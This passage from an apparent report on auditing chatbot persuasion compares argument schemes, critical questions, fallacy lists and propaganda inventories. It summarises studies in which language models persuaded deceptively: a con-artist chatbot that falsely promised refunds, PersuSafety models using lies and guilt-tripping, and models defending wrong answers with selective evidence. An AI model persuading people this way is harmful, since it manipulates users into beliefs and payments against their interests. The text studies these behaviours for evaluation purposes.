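Bezou-Vrakatseli applied it to a comment on the debating site Kialo, which argued that legal abortion improves women's health and safety. The comment had no explicit conclusion, so she used the thesis of the debate, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. The argument doesn't rely on a source's opinion or character. Its conclusion is about a course of action, and it focuses on the outcome, which is positive. She judged that the action promotes a goal but doesn't assist someone else, so she classified the comment as an argument from positive consequences. The half-price offer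 would follow the same path, but Dr Marsh's recommendation would branch off at the first step because it relies on a source.

One of these answers is disputable, because giving women access to abortion could well count as assisting someone else. An annotator who thought so would follow a different branch. Such disagreements can still arise with the key, but it shows the exact step at which two annotators disagreed, which is more useful than knowing only that they chose different schemes.

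Jean Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments is a rival to Walton's classification. Walton's schemes are patterns collected from everyday argument, and they sometimes overlap. Wagemans instead derives his types by combining answers to three questions, as Bezou-Vrakatseli's chapter in Castagna and colleagues' handbook explains.

Wagemans classifies an argument by three questions. The first is whether the argument is first-order, relying on its content, or second-order, relying on a source. The second is whether the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate. "Somnavel is worth buying because Somnavel is cheap" is a predicate argument, since only the predicate changes. "Somnavel is safe because camomile tea is safe" is a subject argument, since only the subject changes. The third question is whether each statement expresses a fact, a value or a policy. The half-price offer is a first-order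 predicate argument that supports a policy with a fact, which Wagemans abbreviates to 1-pre-PF.

Bezou-Vrakatseli considers Walton's classification more comprehensive and Wagemans's more practical, and hopes to combine them. She found that Walton's arguments from positive consequences often have the code 1-pre-PF in Wagemans's system, so the two systems partly agree. Wagemans's method can require rewording, as when she had to rephrase the abortion argument slightly so that its premise and conclusion had the same subject. For an auditor, the main reason to prefer Walton is that his schemes come with critical questions. The code 1-pre-PF describes how the half-price argument is built, but the auditor still has to work out how it might fail.

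### Getting a model to write the questions

Walton's questions are templates with blanks for the expert, the field and the claim, which someone has to fill in. For their 2024 paper, Calvo Figueras and Agerri filled in the blanks by hand for 21 passages from the 2016 American election debates and *Moral Maze*, a BBC discussion programme. They produced 129 questions about 51 arguments, and had to correct the grammar of nearly two in five of the questions.

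They also had two small open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, write critical questions without the templates. Only 137 of the 495 attempts (28 per cent) were both relevant and capable of weakening an argument. Others introduced topics the speaker hadn't mentioned, challenged views the speaker didn't hold, or asked something that would fit any argument, such as what assumptions it makes.

Only a quarter of the good questions matched a template question about the same argument. The templates produced more questions about exceptions and about the link between premises and conclusion, but none that asked for a definition, as 16 per cent of the models' valid questions did. Somebody reading the supplement reply could reasonably ask what counted as "slept better", since ten more minutes a night would be much less impressive than two more hours. None of the six questions about Dr Marsh covers this.

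In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) assembled 4,976 questions about 220 passages to test more models. Journalists and fact-checkers marked each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. In their last round of training, two of these annotators reached a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even professionals often disagree about whether a question would challenge an argument.

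Eleven models then each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. A model's score was the percentage of its questions that matched a reference question marked useful, averaged over three automatic matching methods. Scores ranged from 41.8% for a small DeepSeek model to 56.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are probably underestimates, because a good question with no match counted as a failure. The models are also far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what an auditor could achieve now.

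In a side experiment that matters more for audits, the researchers asked three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the questions directly, using much the same criteria as the human annotators. No model's agreement with the human labels exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Claude did far better when it only had to match each question to one that people had already labelled, reaching a kappa of 0.57 with a person doing the same matching. An auditor who wants a model to assess critical questions should therefore have people label a good set of examples first, or check that a newer model can judge the questions reliably without them.

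A 2025 competition used the same test passages. The best score was 67.6, according to *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025). *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning method, in which one model wrote eight candidate questions and a second model picked the best three. The paper emphasises small open models that can run on a student's laptop, but the team also submitted a version that used GPT-4o for both jobs, and it had the highest automatic score of their three entries. The organisers report that the two top teams relied on proprietary models.

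Favero and colleagues also tested whether Walton's theory helped. Without any schemes in the prompt, 57.7 per cent of the selected questions were useful. Adding the relevant schemes gave 56.5 per cent, and giving each scheme a separate prompt gave 51.6 per cent. The best result, 62.4 per cent, came from generating questions both with and without schemes and using the second model to select from them. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since a similar combination scored 57.2 per cent on a larger set of passages. Still, it fits the 2024 finding that questions from templates and questions from models tend to expose different weaknesses. Three of the four best teams also used scheme labels in some way.

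### Counting the answered questions

The simplest measure is how many of the critical questions are answered in the argument. Chang and Chang include this in TRACE, their proposed format for recording an AI system's reasoning before the system acts on it. They define critical-question coverage as the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. If an auditor decides that only the question about Dr Marsh's field is answered in the supplement reply, coverage for that argument is 1/6, or about 0.17. In Chang and Chang's own example, the argument is that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better at maths. None of its critical questions are answered, so its coverage is zero.

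They then calculate SchemeFit by multiplying coverage by an F1 score for identifying the scheme. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true labels that the annotator found. If the F1 is 0.8 and the coverage is 1/6, SchemeFit is about 0.13. An audit of persuasion would do better to report the two numbers separately, because coverage describes the chatbot's argument, while F1 describes the skill of whoever labelled it. A chatbot shouldn't get a worse score because its auditor mistook an argument from expert opinion for one from popular opinion.

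Coverage also depends on how auditors divide up the questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's version of the expert-opinion list has eight entries, including separate ones for whether the speaker quotes the expert and whether the expert's words are clear. A reply that answered one of the eight would score 1/8. This is harmless if auditors use the same list throughout, but it makes scores from different audits hard to compare. A high score also doesn't guarantee quality. If the chatbot added that "all leading specialists agree", it would answer the question about consistency and raise its coverage to 2/6, whether or not the statement was true.

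Chang and Chang anticipate part of this problem by also requiring a check on the evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, TRACE allows a verdict of "defer", which has to name the missing information. In Dr Marsh's case, an auditor could report that the argument is unresolved until someone finds out who pays her. For causal claims such as the 87 per cent, TRACE uses critical questions as an initial screen and statistical tests, where available, to decide the verdict. Chang and Chang report no experiments with TRACE, which is so far only a design, and they say that a simpler system that fills in the whole record in one step might do just as well.

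### Making models defend their moral verdicts

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert present a fuller test that scores how good the answers are. They wanted to evaluate moral reasoning in cases where people disagree about the right answer, so they examined how well a model could defend its verdict, whichever verdict it reached. They used 200 dilemmas from the part of the MoralChoice collection in which neither option is clearly preferable.

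The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The procedure had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers collected the reasoning it had produced beforehand and the justification it gave to the reader, and put each through the remaining phases separately.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each text. It chose from thirteen schemes relevant to moral deliberation, with about forty-five more in reserve, and reworded the critical questions to fit the dilemma.
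3. The model under test answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently scored the answers.

The scoring follows the philosopher Trudy Govier, who holds that the premises of a good argument must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), must be relevant to the conclusion, and must together provide adequate grounds for it. Suppose a critic asks whether other experts agree with Dr Marsh. "She runs a large clinic" may be acceptable, but it is irrelevant. "Two doctors at her clinic agree" is relevant but gives weak grounds, since they work for her. Irrelevant premises can't provide grounds, so the grounds condition is the hardest to meet.

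The judges marked each condition as unmet, partly met or fully met, for every answer and again for the defence as a whole. For the whole defence, the last condition was whether it dealt sufficiently with the questions. They also recorded whether the model held a stable position, but the researchers left this out of the main score.

Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges make 7,200 possible sets of scores. Of these, 400 are missing because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning and 22 because of refusals or formatting errors, leaving 6,778. The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama to 0.89 for GPT-5.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

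The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed at least one condition, and people settled the other 352 cases. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because only 18.2 per cent of the scored defences failed, and two judges who each failed that proportion at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement was also lowest for the two models that failed most, with the judges disagreeing on 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's. The ranking of the other models is more reliable than the exact failure rates of these two.

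Claude failed in 54.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 50.6 per cent, and together they accounted for about two thirds of all failures. The other models' failure rates ranged from 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 per cent for Mistral. Llama often ignored the required answer format, which interfered with the scoring. Claude was judging its own defences, but GPT-5.4 found them insufficient about as often as Claude did.

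Most failures concerned the grounds for individual answers or the sufficiency of the whole defence. Few concerned acceptability, and hardly any concerned relevance. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, with medians of 738 and 767 words, so length doesn't explain the failures. The weak ones contained more words like "might" and "perhaps", about 13 per thousand words compared with 9 in the rest. When challenged, the models tended to qualify their claims, and they contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1 per cent of cases.

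The reasoning and the justification often used different schemes. Among the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score, the mismatch rate ranged from about 20 per cent of dilemmas for Gemini to 42 per cent for Llama. The most common scheme in both texts was value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it promotes a goal that some value supports. It made up about 72 per cent of the reasoning and 67 per cent of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning to 16 per cent of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models reframe their arguments for readers because consequences are easier to defend briefly. Some mismatches may only reflect inconsistent labelling, because a single model assigned all the schemes. The researchers also had only summaries of Claude's and Gemini's reasoning.

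The defences of the reasoning scored slightly higher than those of the justifications, by up to about 0.04. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because a model could see both texts when defending its reasoning and only one when defending its justification.

### Adapting the protocol to persuasion

Henselmans and colleagues tested moral justification. They did not ask the models to persuade anyone, and no users took part. A high score means that a verdict stood up to another model's questioning, but a person reading the same defence might still find it unconvincing.

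An auditor of persuasion would first need different material, such as conversations in which a chatbot recommends a product or argues for a policy. The auditor would also have to label more than one scheme per text, because the protocol tests only the most prominent argument. The supplement reply contains at least four arguments, and a chatbot could follow a strong, prominent argument with a weak one that the protocol would miss. The thirteen preferred schemes would need revising, since the researchers chose them for moral dilemmas. Where no scheme fits an argument, the auditor would have to write new critical questions.

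Checking facts is a bigger obstacle. A moral dilemma is largely self-contained, and the researchers told the judge not to add anything to it when rewording the questions. That won't work for Dr Marsh, because if the judges couldn't look anything up, the chatbot could invent a second specialist who agrees with her and get full marks for consistency. The judges would need search tools or a file of verified facts, and even then they might not be able to find out some things, such as whether the manufacturer pays her privately.

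The auditor should also score the chatbot's first reply, before asking any critical questions. The protocol puts all six questions to the model, but few people who ask about sleep remedies will question a chatbot about its expert that thoroughly. If the chatbot mentions Dr Marsh's link to the manufacturer only when questioned, most users won't learn of it. Measuring coverage in the first reply would reveal this omission, and comparing that reply with the later answers would show how much the chatbot disclosed only when asked.

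Finally, the scoring would have to treat concessions differently. Suppose the user asks where the 87 per cent comes from, and the chatbot admits that it can't find a source and that the supplement might not help. A user would want that admission, but it could lower the chatbot's scores for grounds and stability. GPT-4's persistence with the consultants, by contrast, might have scored well on stability. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one, and they call for tests in which the people affected can accept or reject what the model concedes. There may be no other way to tell with moral dilemmas. But the auditor can often check a factual claim, and if the 87 per cent has no source, admitting it should raise the chatbot's score.

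## The case for fallacy lists and inventories of persuasion techniques

Critical questions help an auditor judge how well an argument holds up. Supporters of fallacy lists and technique inventories think an auditor looking for wrongdoing needs a list of wrongs, each specific enough to count. If an audit finds that a chatbot invented a deadline in 12 of 100 replies, the developer knows what to fix, and another auditor can check a rival's model for the same thing. Finding pathos in 60 of 100 replies is much less useful, because most of it may be harmless.

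Lists also cover the parts of a reply that contain no argument. An insult or a slogan has no premises, so it fits none of Walton's schemes and has no critical questions. An annotator with a list only has to decide whether the reply contains the move described. The DeepMind researchers used this method to count eight types of manipulative cues.

Somebody still has to decide which moves belong on the list, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than half a century.

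### What makes a move fallacious

In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin published *Fallacies*, an attack on what he called the standard treatment, the chapter of stock examples in logic textbooks such as Copi's. Textbook authors usually defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. Hamblin objected that some of the fallacies they listed don't fit this definition. Begging the question means assuming what you set out to prove, as in "Somnavel works, so Somnavel works." That argument is useless but valid, since the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true. Textbooks also listed "Have you stopped cheating in exams?" as a fallacy, but a question can't be valid or invalid. Hamblin complained that logicians had theories of correct reasoning but no theory of fallacy. He suggested treating fallacies as faults in a dialogue, with explicit rules about what each speaker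 may say and what saying it commits them to.

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who worked in Amsterdam, drew up rules of this kind for an ideal "critical discussion", in which two people try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. Their 1992 book *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* gives ten. The first forbids either party to stop the other from putting forward a view or doubting one, and another requires anyone who puts forward a view to defend it when asked. They define a fallacy as a breach of any of the ten rules. This definition can cover both fallacies that are valid arguments and fallacies that aren't arguments at all, because all of them obstruct the discussion. Threatening people or playing on their pity breaks the first rule, since it pressures them to drop their doubts.

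Walton agreed that fallacies are faults in dialogue, but he thought each kind of dialogue has its own standards. People try to persuade each other, but they also negotiate, seek information, decide what to do together and quarrel. The same move can be sound in one kind of dialogue and fallacious in another. "Then we'll buy from someone else" is normal when haggling over a price, but it's no reason to believe that a product is unsafe. A speaker can also slip from one kind of dialogue into another without telling the listener, as when advice turns into a sales pitch.

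How an auditor judges an appeal to authority depends heavily on the choice of theory. An auditor working from the old textbook lists might mark the chatbot's appeal to Dr Marsh's recommendation as a fallacy because experts can be wrong. Hamblin would have found that too hasty. He pointed out that writers had listed the argument from authority among valid forms about as often as among fallacies. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would look for a broken rule. If the user asked for evidence and the chatbot answered "trust me, I've read all the research", it would be offering a personal guarantee instead of defending its claim. If Dr Marsh specialised in something other than sleep, the chatbot would be misapplying an acceptable form of argument. If she is a real expert who said what the chatbot reports, van Eemeren and Grootendorst would have little to object to.

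Walton would also ask what kind of conversation the user thought they were having. Viewers of a television advertisement expect the expert to be paid. Someone who asks a chatbot about sleep is seeking information, so a paid endorsement would mislead them even if Dr Marsh's words were identical. Walton was also wary of speakers who cite an expert to end the discussion, for instance by telling the user that only a doctor could question the advice.

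On the two later accounts, then, an auditor can't count every mention of an expert as a fallacy. The label's definition has to include the condition that makes the appeal wrong. Only some of the lists that AI researchers use include that condition.

### LOGIC and MAFALDA

Researchers need labelled examples to train models to recognise fallacies and to test whether they can. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released a widely used set, LOGIC, in 2022. It has 2,449 short examples, mostly from quiz websites, under 13 labels. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) lists all 13 labels, which include false causality, circular claim, appeal to emotion, false dilemma and "fallacy of credibility". A companion set, LogicClimate, has 1,079 examples from news articles about climate change. LOGIC is still used as a test. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes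 it among 46 tasks for measuring how well language models handle arguments.

LOGIC has some of the weaknesses that Hamblin saw in textbooks. Its teaching examples are simpler than most real arguments. Some of its labels also cover several different faults, according to *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026). "Intentional fallacy" includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts, and saving a generalisation by declaring that the counterexamples don't count. A speaker can shift the burden of proof in one sentence but can move the goalposts only over the course of a conversation. An auditor who reported a rise in "intentional fallacies" would have to reread the replies to find out which faults had become more common.

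LOGIC also has no label for a sound argument. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) therefore took its sound examples from a different collection, made up of sentence pairs in which the first may or may not imply the second. In one pair, the fact that two boys throw pebbles into water implies that pebbles are being thrown into water by two boys. This is fairly easy to tell apart from a fallacy on a quiz site, but an auditor has the harder task of telling a good appeal to an expert from a bad one.

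By 2023 there were also too many lists. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting* used five datasets whose lists had 5, 15, 13 and 9 labels (two of the datasets shared a list), and identified 28 distinct fallacies among the 42 labels. In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) merged several earlier datasets and fitted their labels into one classification, which groups the fallacies under ethos, pathos and logos. Their scheme allows a passage to have more than one defensible label. They also relabelled part of the material by hand and wrote an explanation for every label. Such explanations are useful for auditing because a developer who disputes a finding can at least see the reasoning behind it.

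### The news-propaganda inventory

A second family of lists comes from the study of propaganda. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021), the report of a competition to detect persuasion techniques in memes, mentions inventories going back to 1939 and uses one with 22 techniques, two of which apply only to images. In 2023 Jakub Piskorski and colleagues published a version for news articles, with 23 techniques in six groups. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) defines the groups and expands the list to 25. The table lists the 23 techniques from the 2023 version.

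| Group | What the text does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets the people involved instead of the topic | Guilt by association, name calling (or labelling), charges of hypocrisy, attacks on someone's reputation, casting doubt |
| Justification | Makes a statement and supports it with an explanation or appeal | Flag waving, appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice |
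| Simplification | Oversimplifies a cause, a consequence or the available choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, red herring, whataboutism |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way, without arguing for it | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language to affect the reader's emotions | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

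The inventory covers insults, slogans and repetition, which a list of bad arguments would miss. It also works sentence by sentence, so software can highlight the techniques in an article for a fact-checker. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that does this, although its detector still makes many mistakes.

However, the inventory is too broad to serve as a list of wrongs. The definition of justification would fit almost any argument, good or bad, and the annotation guidelines apply "appeal to authority" to genuine experts as well as bogus ones. Even name calling includes labels that the audience would find attractive, according to the definitions in *PCoT* (2025). A text that uses these techniques is also not necessarily untrue. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques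 with 48 strategies found in misinformation. Thirteen match directly and seven partly, but the propaganda list describes rhetoric that may accompany true statements, while misinformation often also involves weak or faked evidence.

Aristotle's three appeals don't distinguish proper use from misuse. In 2022, Amalie Pauli, Leon Derczynski and Ira Assent tried to add that distinction by reorganising existing labels as misuses of each appeal. Citing an irrelevant expert would be a misuse of ethos, exaggerating a threat a misuse of pathos, and generalising hastily a misuse of logos. This gives an auditor something to object to while leaving the appeals themselves neutral. *Hatred Stems from Ignorance!* (2024) summarises their main finding, that such misuse is common in misinformation. But Pauli, Derczynski and Assent took their examples of misuse from earlier datasets, so their labels are only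 as good as the judgements of the people who annotated those datasets.

More recent work also suggests that the six groups are informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, asked four language models which groups appeared in a news article or post, along with five emotions and six roles such as aggressor or sufferer. They softened any label on which the models disagreed, then trained a disinformation detector on the labels. Overall, the detector outperformed the rival methods they tested. It used all 17 features as well as the text, so the result doesn't show how much the six persuasion groups contributed.

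### Two sets of labels for the supplement reply

The reply about Somnavel looks different depending on the list. The table's fallacy column uses nine labels that Tariq Alhindi and colleagues applied to texts about climate change, because *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) defines each in one line.

| Passage | Fallacy list | News-propaganda inventory |
|---|---|---|
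| "I'd go with Somnavel" | None | None |
| Dr Marsh, a sleep specialist, recommends it | None, if her expertise is real | Appeal to authority |
| 87 per cent slept better within two weeks | False cause | Causal oversimplification |
| "You owe it to your family" | Red herring, arguably | Appeal to values |
| The half-price offer ends tonight | Red herring, arguably | Appeal to time |

The columns agree only on the 87 per cent, where both labels mark the unsupported inference from improvement to cause. They differ most over Dr Marsh. The fallacy list's label for irrelevant authority applies only to someone without relevant expertise, and she is a sleep specialist. The inventory has no such condition, so an annotator would mark her recommendation however much she knew about sleep supplements.

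The fallacy list handles the last two passages badly. A red herring diverts attention to an irrelevant issue, but the user's family and the price are irrelevant only to whether Somnavel works, not to whether to buy it. Labeling both passages as red herrings would also lose the difference between guilt and haste. LOGIC would do a little better with the passage about the family, since it has a label for appeals to emotion. The inventory gives the two passages different labels, but neither label depends on whether the pressure is fair. "Appeal to time" would fit a real sale that ends tonight as well as an invented one.

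An auditor would therefore count one clear fallacy and two doubtful ones in the reply using the first list, and four techniques using the second. Because the same reply produces different counts, a comparison between two chatbots is meaningful only if the auditor applies the same list to both.

### Strategy counts for a fundraiser, a con artist and a hotel agent

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, provide a large set of counts from conversations with people. They tested whether a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training would make them harder to persuade. In the study, 274 American adults took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI, and then each talked to one of three chatbots. The first raised money for Save the Children. The second played a con artist in an adaptation of MakeMePay, an OpenAI test, and was told to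 "manipulate" the person into handing over some of an imaginary $100. The third recommended hotels in New York and favoured the ones the researchers had chosen to promote.

GPT-4o then labelled every sentence the chatbots wrote, using a list of persuasion techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. Zeng's team originally built the list to study how people persuade language models to break their rules. The table gives the number of sentences in each main category, with percentages in brackets.

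| Category | Donation | MakeMePay | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | 139 (2.7) | 339 (9.4) | 436 (23.2) |
| Relationship | 395 (7.8) | 320 (8.9) | 75 (4.0) |
| Scarcity | 2 (0.0) | 230 (6.4) | 282 (15.0) |
| Emotion | 363 (7.1) | 181 (5.0) | 143 (7.6) |
| Information | 519 (10.2) | 85 (2.4) | 125 (6.7) |
| Credibility | 451 (8.9) | 82 (2.3) | 105 (5.6) |
| Unethical strategies | 0 (0.0) | 40 (1.1) | 0 (0.0) |
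| No strategy | 2,648 (52.1) | 1,729 (47.9) | 587 (31.3) |
| All sentences | 5,078 | 3,610 | 1,878 |

The profiles clearly differ, which supports using a detailed list. The fundraiser relied on facts and credibility. The con artist built a relationship, used scarcity to create urgency, and used what the list calls information bias. This category includes techniques such as anchoring, which means mentioning one figure first so that people judge later ones against it. The hotel agent used scarcity and information bias even more heavily but spent less time building a relationship.

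Surprisingly, a model told to do anything in its power to extract money produced only 40 sentences that counted as unethical, 35 of them deception and 5 "social sabotage". The unit of counting explains part of this. The 76 people who talked to the con-artist model had about 540 exchanges with it, so if each of the 40 sentences came in a separate reply, about 7 per cent of replies would contain one, which is still low for a con artist.

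The list's division between ethical and unethical techniques probably matters more. It counts scarcity and information bias as ethical, however the speaker uses them. If Fan and colleagues had counted scarcity as unethical, the con artist's rate of unethical techniques would have risen from 1.1 to 7.5 per cent of sentences, but the hotel agent's would have risen from zero to 15 per cent, twice the con artist's. That would also be unfair, because the researchers had deliberately given the promoted hotels few free rooms. An agent that mentioned this was reporting the data it had, whereas the con artist had no product that could run out.

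Labelling sentences separately could also hide lies. One participant agreed to pay because the chatbot had said they could get a refund. On its own, that promise looks like an ordinary commercial offer, and a labeller would have to know that there was nothing to refund before calling it deceptive. One of the researchers also checked 210 of GPT-4o's labels and found 88 per cent correct. An error rate of 12 per cent is large compared with a category that makes up 1 per cent of the sentences. Participants rated the con artist as less ethical than the fundraiser, with average scores of 4.89 and 5.58, and 22 of the 76 agreed to pay the con artist.

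Other researchers revised the list in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which keeps 31 of the techniques as "aligned" and divides the rest into coercive and distortive ones. It also splits "exploiting weakness" into belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation, for a total of 11 misaligned techniques. An auditor could use these narrower labels to say more exactly what a model did wrong. But the basic problem remains that techniques are judged aligned or misaligned before anyone sees how a model uses them. Social proof and appeals to experts, for example, still count as aligned by definition.

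### PersuSafety's unethical strategies

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of that problem by listing only unethical strategies and including what makes them wrong in many of the definitions. Its test, PersuSafety, has 15 strategies under four headings: emotional manipulation, coercive control, deception and vulnerability exploitation. "False scarcity", for instance, requires the urgency to be false, so a genuine sale wouldn't count. The chatbot's line about the user's family might count as "guilt tripping", but its use of Dr Marsh would count as one of the strategies only if the chatbot were pretending to be her.

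The researchers wrote 472 tasks with harmful goals, such as selling a dubious financial plan, and 100 with ethically neutral ones. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 played the persuader and GPT-4o played the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored every strategy in each conversation as 0 if absent, 1 if doubtful and 2 if clearly present. Human reviewers judged 92.6 per cent of its assessments correct.

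Deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common strategies in most of the models. In the harmful tasks that the researchers analysed most closely, deceptive information averaged 1.81 out of 2. This contrasts sharply with the 1.1 per cent in the MakeMePay conversations, but the methods differed in almost every important way. Liu and colleagues' judge had the true facts of each case, so it could recognise a lie. It scored whole conversations, in which one clear lie could be enough for the maximum score, and it was instructed to avoid missing any unethical strategy. The persuaders were also given a list of strategies to choose from, with definitions. PersuSafety therefore shows how the models behaved when offered these strategies, which may be worse than how they would behave unprompted.

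Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used more unethical strategies than the other models in the ones it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's willingness to refuse doesn't predict how it behaves in the tasks it accepts. That may be right, but they scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted, so the scores come from different sets of tasks. If Claude accepted mainly the tasks whose harm was hard to spot, its score would reflect an unusual selection. Settling this would require comparing the models on tasks that all of them accepted.

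The neutral tasks are more worrying, since nobody had given the models a harmful goal. When Claude knew about the target's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. The emotional appeals score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.47 to 1.07. The prompt was again partly responsible, because it told the persuader to choose strategies to suit the target's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". Pressure such as a deadline or a penalty for failure had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average across all strategies from 0.24 to 0.29.

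### Selective evidence

Deception and appeals to guilt are easy to recognise as wrongs, but the use of evidence is harder to judge because good arguments depend on it too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models to change a second model's opinion, rewarding them by how far that opinion moved. They also had a language model label the messages in their experiments with eight strategies: commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity, scarcity, credibility, evidence and impact (stressing how much the matter would affect people). Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common in both larger and smaller models.

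This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because none of the eight labels covers deception, so on that point it could hardly have been different. The labeller also had to name three strategies for every message. By contrast, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used both the propaganda inventory and Zeng's list, and allowed for messages that used no technique. In one of Cheng and You's examples, an untrained model argues against banning smartphones for under-16s without citing any research, while a trained version cites two studies by author and year. Both citations would count as evidence even if the studies were invented.

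Real evidence can also mislead if the speaker leaves out the rest. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, observed this in models that are now several generations old. They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Claude model to convince an audience that a wrong answer was definitely correct. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had to defend "trouble". It wrote, plausibly, that governments face problems that slow down their decisions, and concluded that "trouble" was definitely correct.

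GPT-4 Turbo checked the explanations for ten strategies. It found selective evidence in 67 to 79 per cent of the explanations for the common-sense questions, depending on the model, and in 43 to 67 per cent of those for a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another. Across both tasks, it found logical fallacies in only 6 to 28 per cent and appeals to authority in at most 5 per cent. LOGIC has no label for selective evidence, so an auditor who used it could have missed the most characteristic fault in many of these explanations. The nine-label list does include it, as "cherry picking".

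The researchers had largely asked for this behaviour. Their prompt for the common-sense questions told the models not to acknowledge that other options were possible, which is hard to do without being selective. The wrong answers were also second-best ones, close enough to correct that a model could say something true in their favour. The study is therefore better evidence of how a model argues for an assigned conclusion than of how often it would mislead someone without being told to.

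Ajwani and colleagues repeated the labelling with Zeng's list. This time, the most frequent labels included logical appeal, encouragement and framing, so an auditor using only that list would have recorded that the models defended their wrong answers largely by appealing to logic.

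## The case for measuring persuasion by its effects

Ajwani and colleagues labelled the same misleading explanations with two lists and got two different descriptions. Neither shows whether a reader would have believed the wrong answer. Researchers who measure effects think an audit should start with that question. They see persuasion as something that happens to a listener, so they think only a change in the listener can show it. Under this report's definition, a failed attempt still counts as persuasion, so these researchers measure the efficacy of persuasion.

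The same persuader can succeed with one audience and fail with another, which is one reason to look at the listener. Fan and colleagues used the same three chatbots for everyone in their study, but people who had taken the tutorial on how language models learn had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded than people who had watched the video. The result only just reached statistical significance, but if it is right, an auditor who only labelled the chatbots' sentences would have missed the cause, which was what the listeners had learned beforehand.

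Another reason to measure effects is that the better argument isn't always the more persuasive one. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), 13 people and nine versions of language models took part in 192 debates on British politics. The debating platform tracked each side's commitments and picked a winner by formal rules. Crowd workers also made 9,702 comparisons of how persuasive the debaters were. The models took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking but dropped substantially in the logical one. An auditor who scored only the logic would have misjudged which debaters people found persuasive. However, the crowd workers only gave their opinions about persuasiveness, and nobody checked whether the debates had changed their minds.

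### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should ban advertisements for sleep supplements. They recruit 400 people and ask each to rate their agreement with the ban from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns 200 people to a chatbot that argues for the ban and the other 200 to a chatbot that talks about gardening. After the conversation, everybody rates their agreement again.

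In this invented example, average agreement in the first group rises from 48 to 61, which looks like an effect of 13 points. But the gardening group also rises, from 48 to 51, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two changes:

(61 − 48) − (51 − 48) = 10 percentage points

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If people had picked their own chatbot, those who already leaned towards a ban might have picked the one that argued for it. The gardening conversation is an "active" control, meaning the control group also spends a quarter of an hour typing to a machine, so any effect of the chatting itself cancels out.

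An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Researchers therefore often also report how many people switched sides.

### AI against expert persuaders

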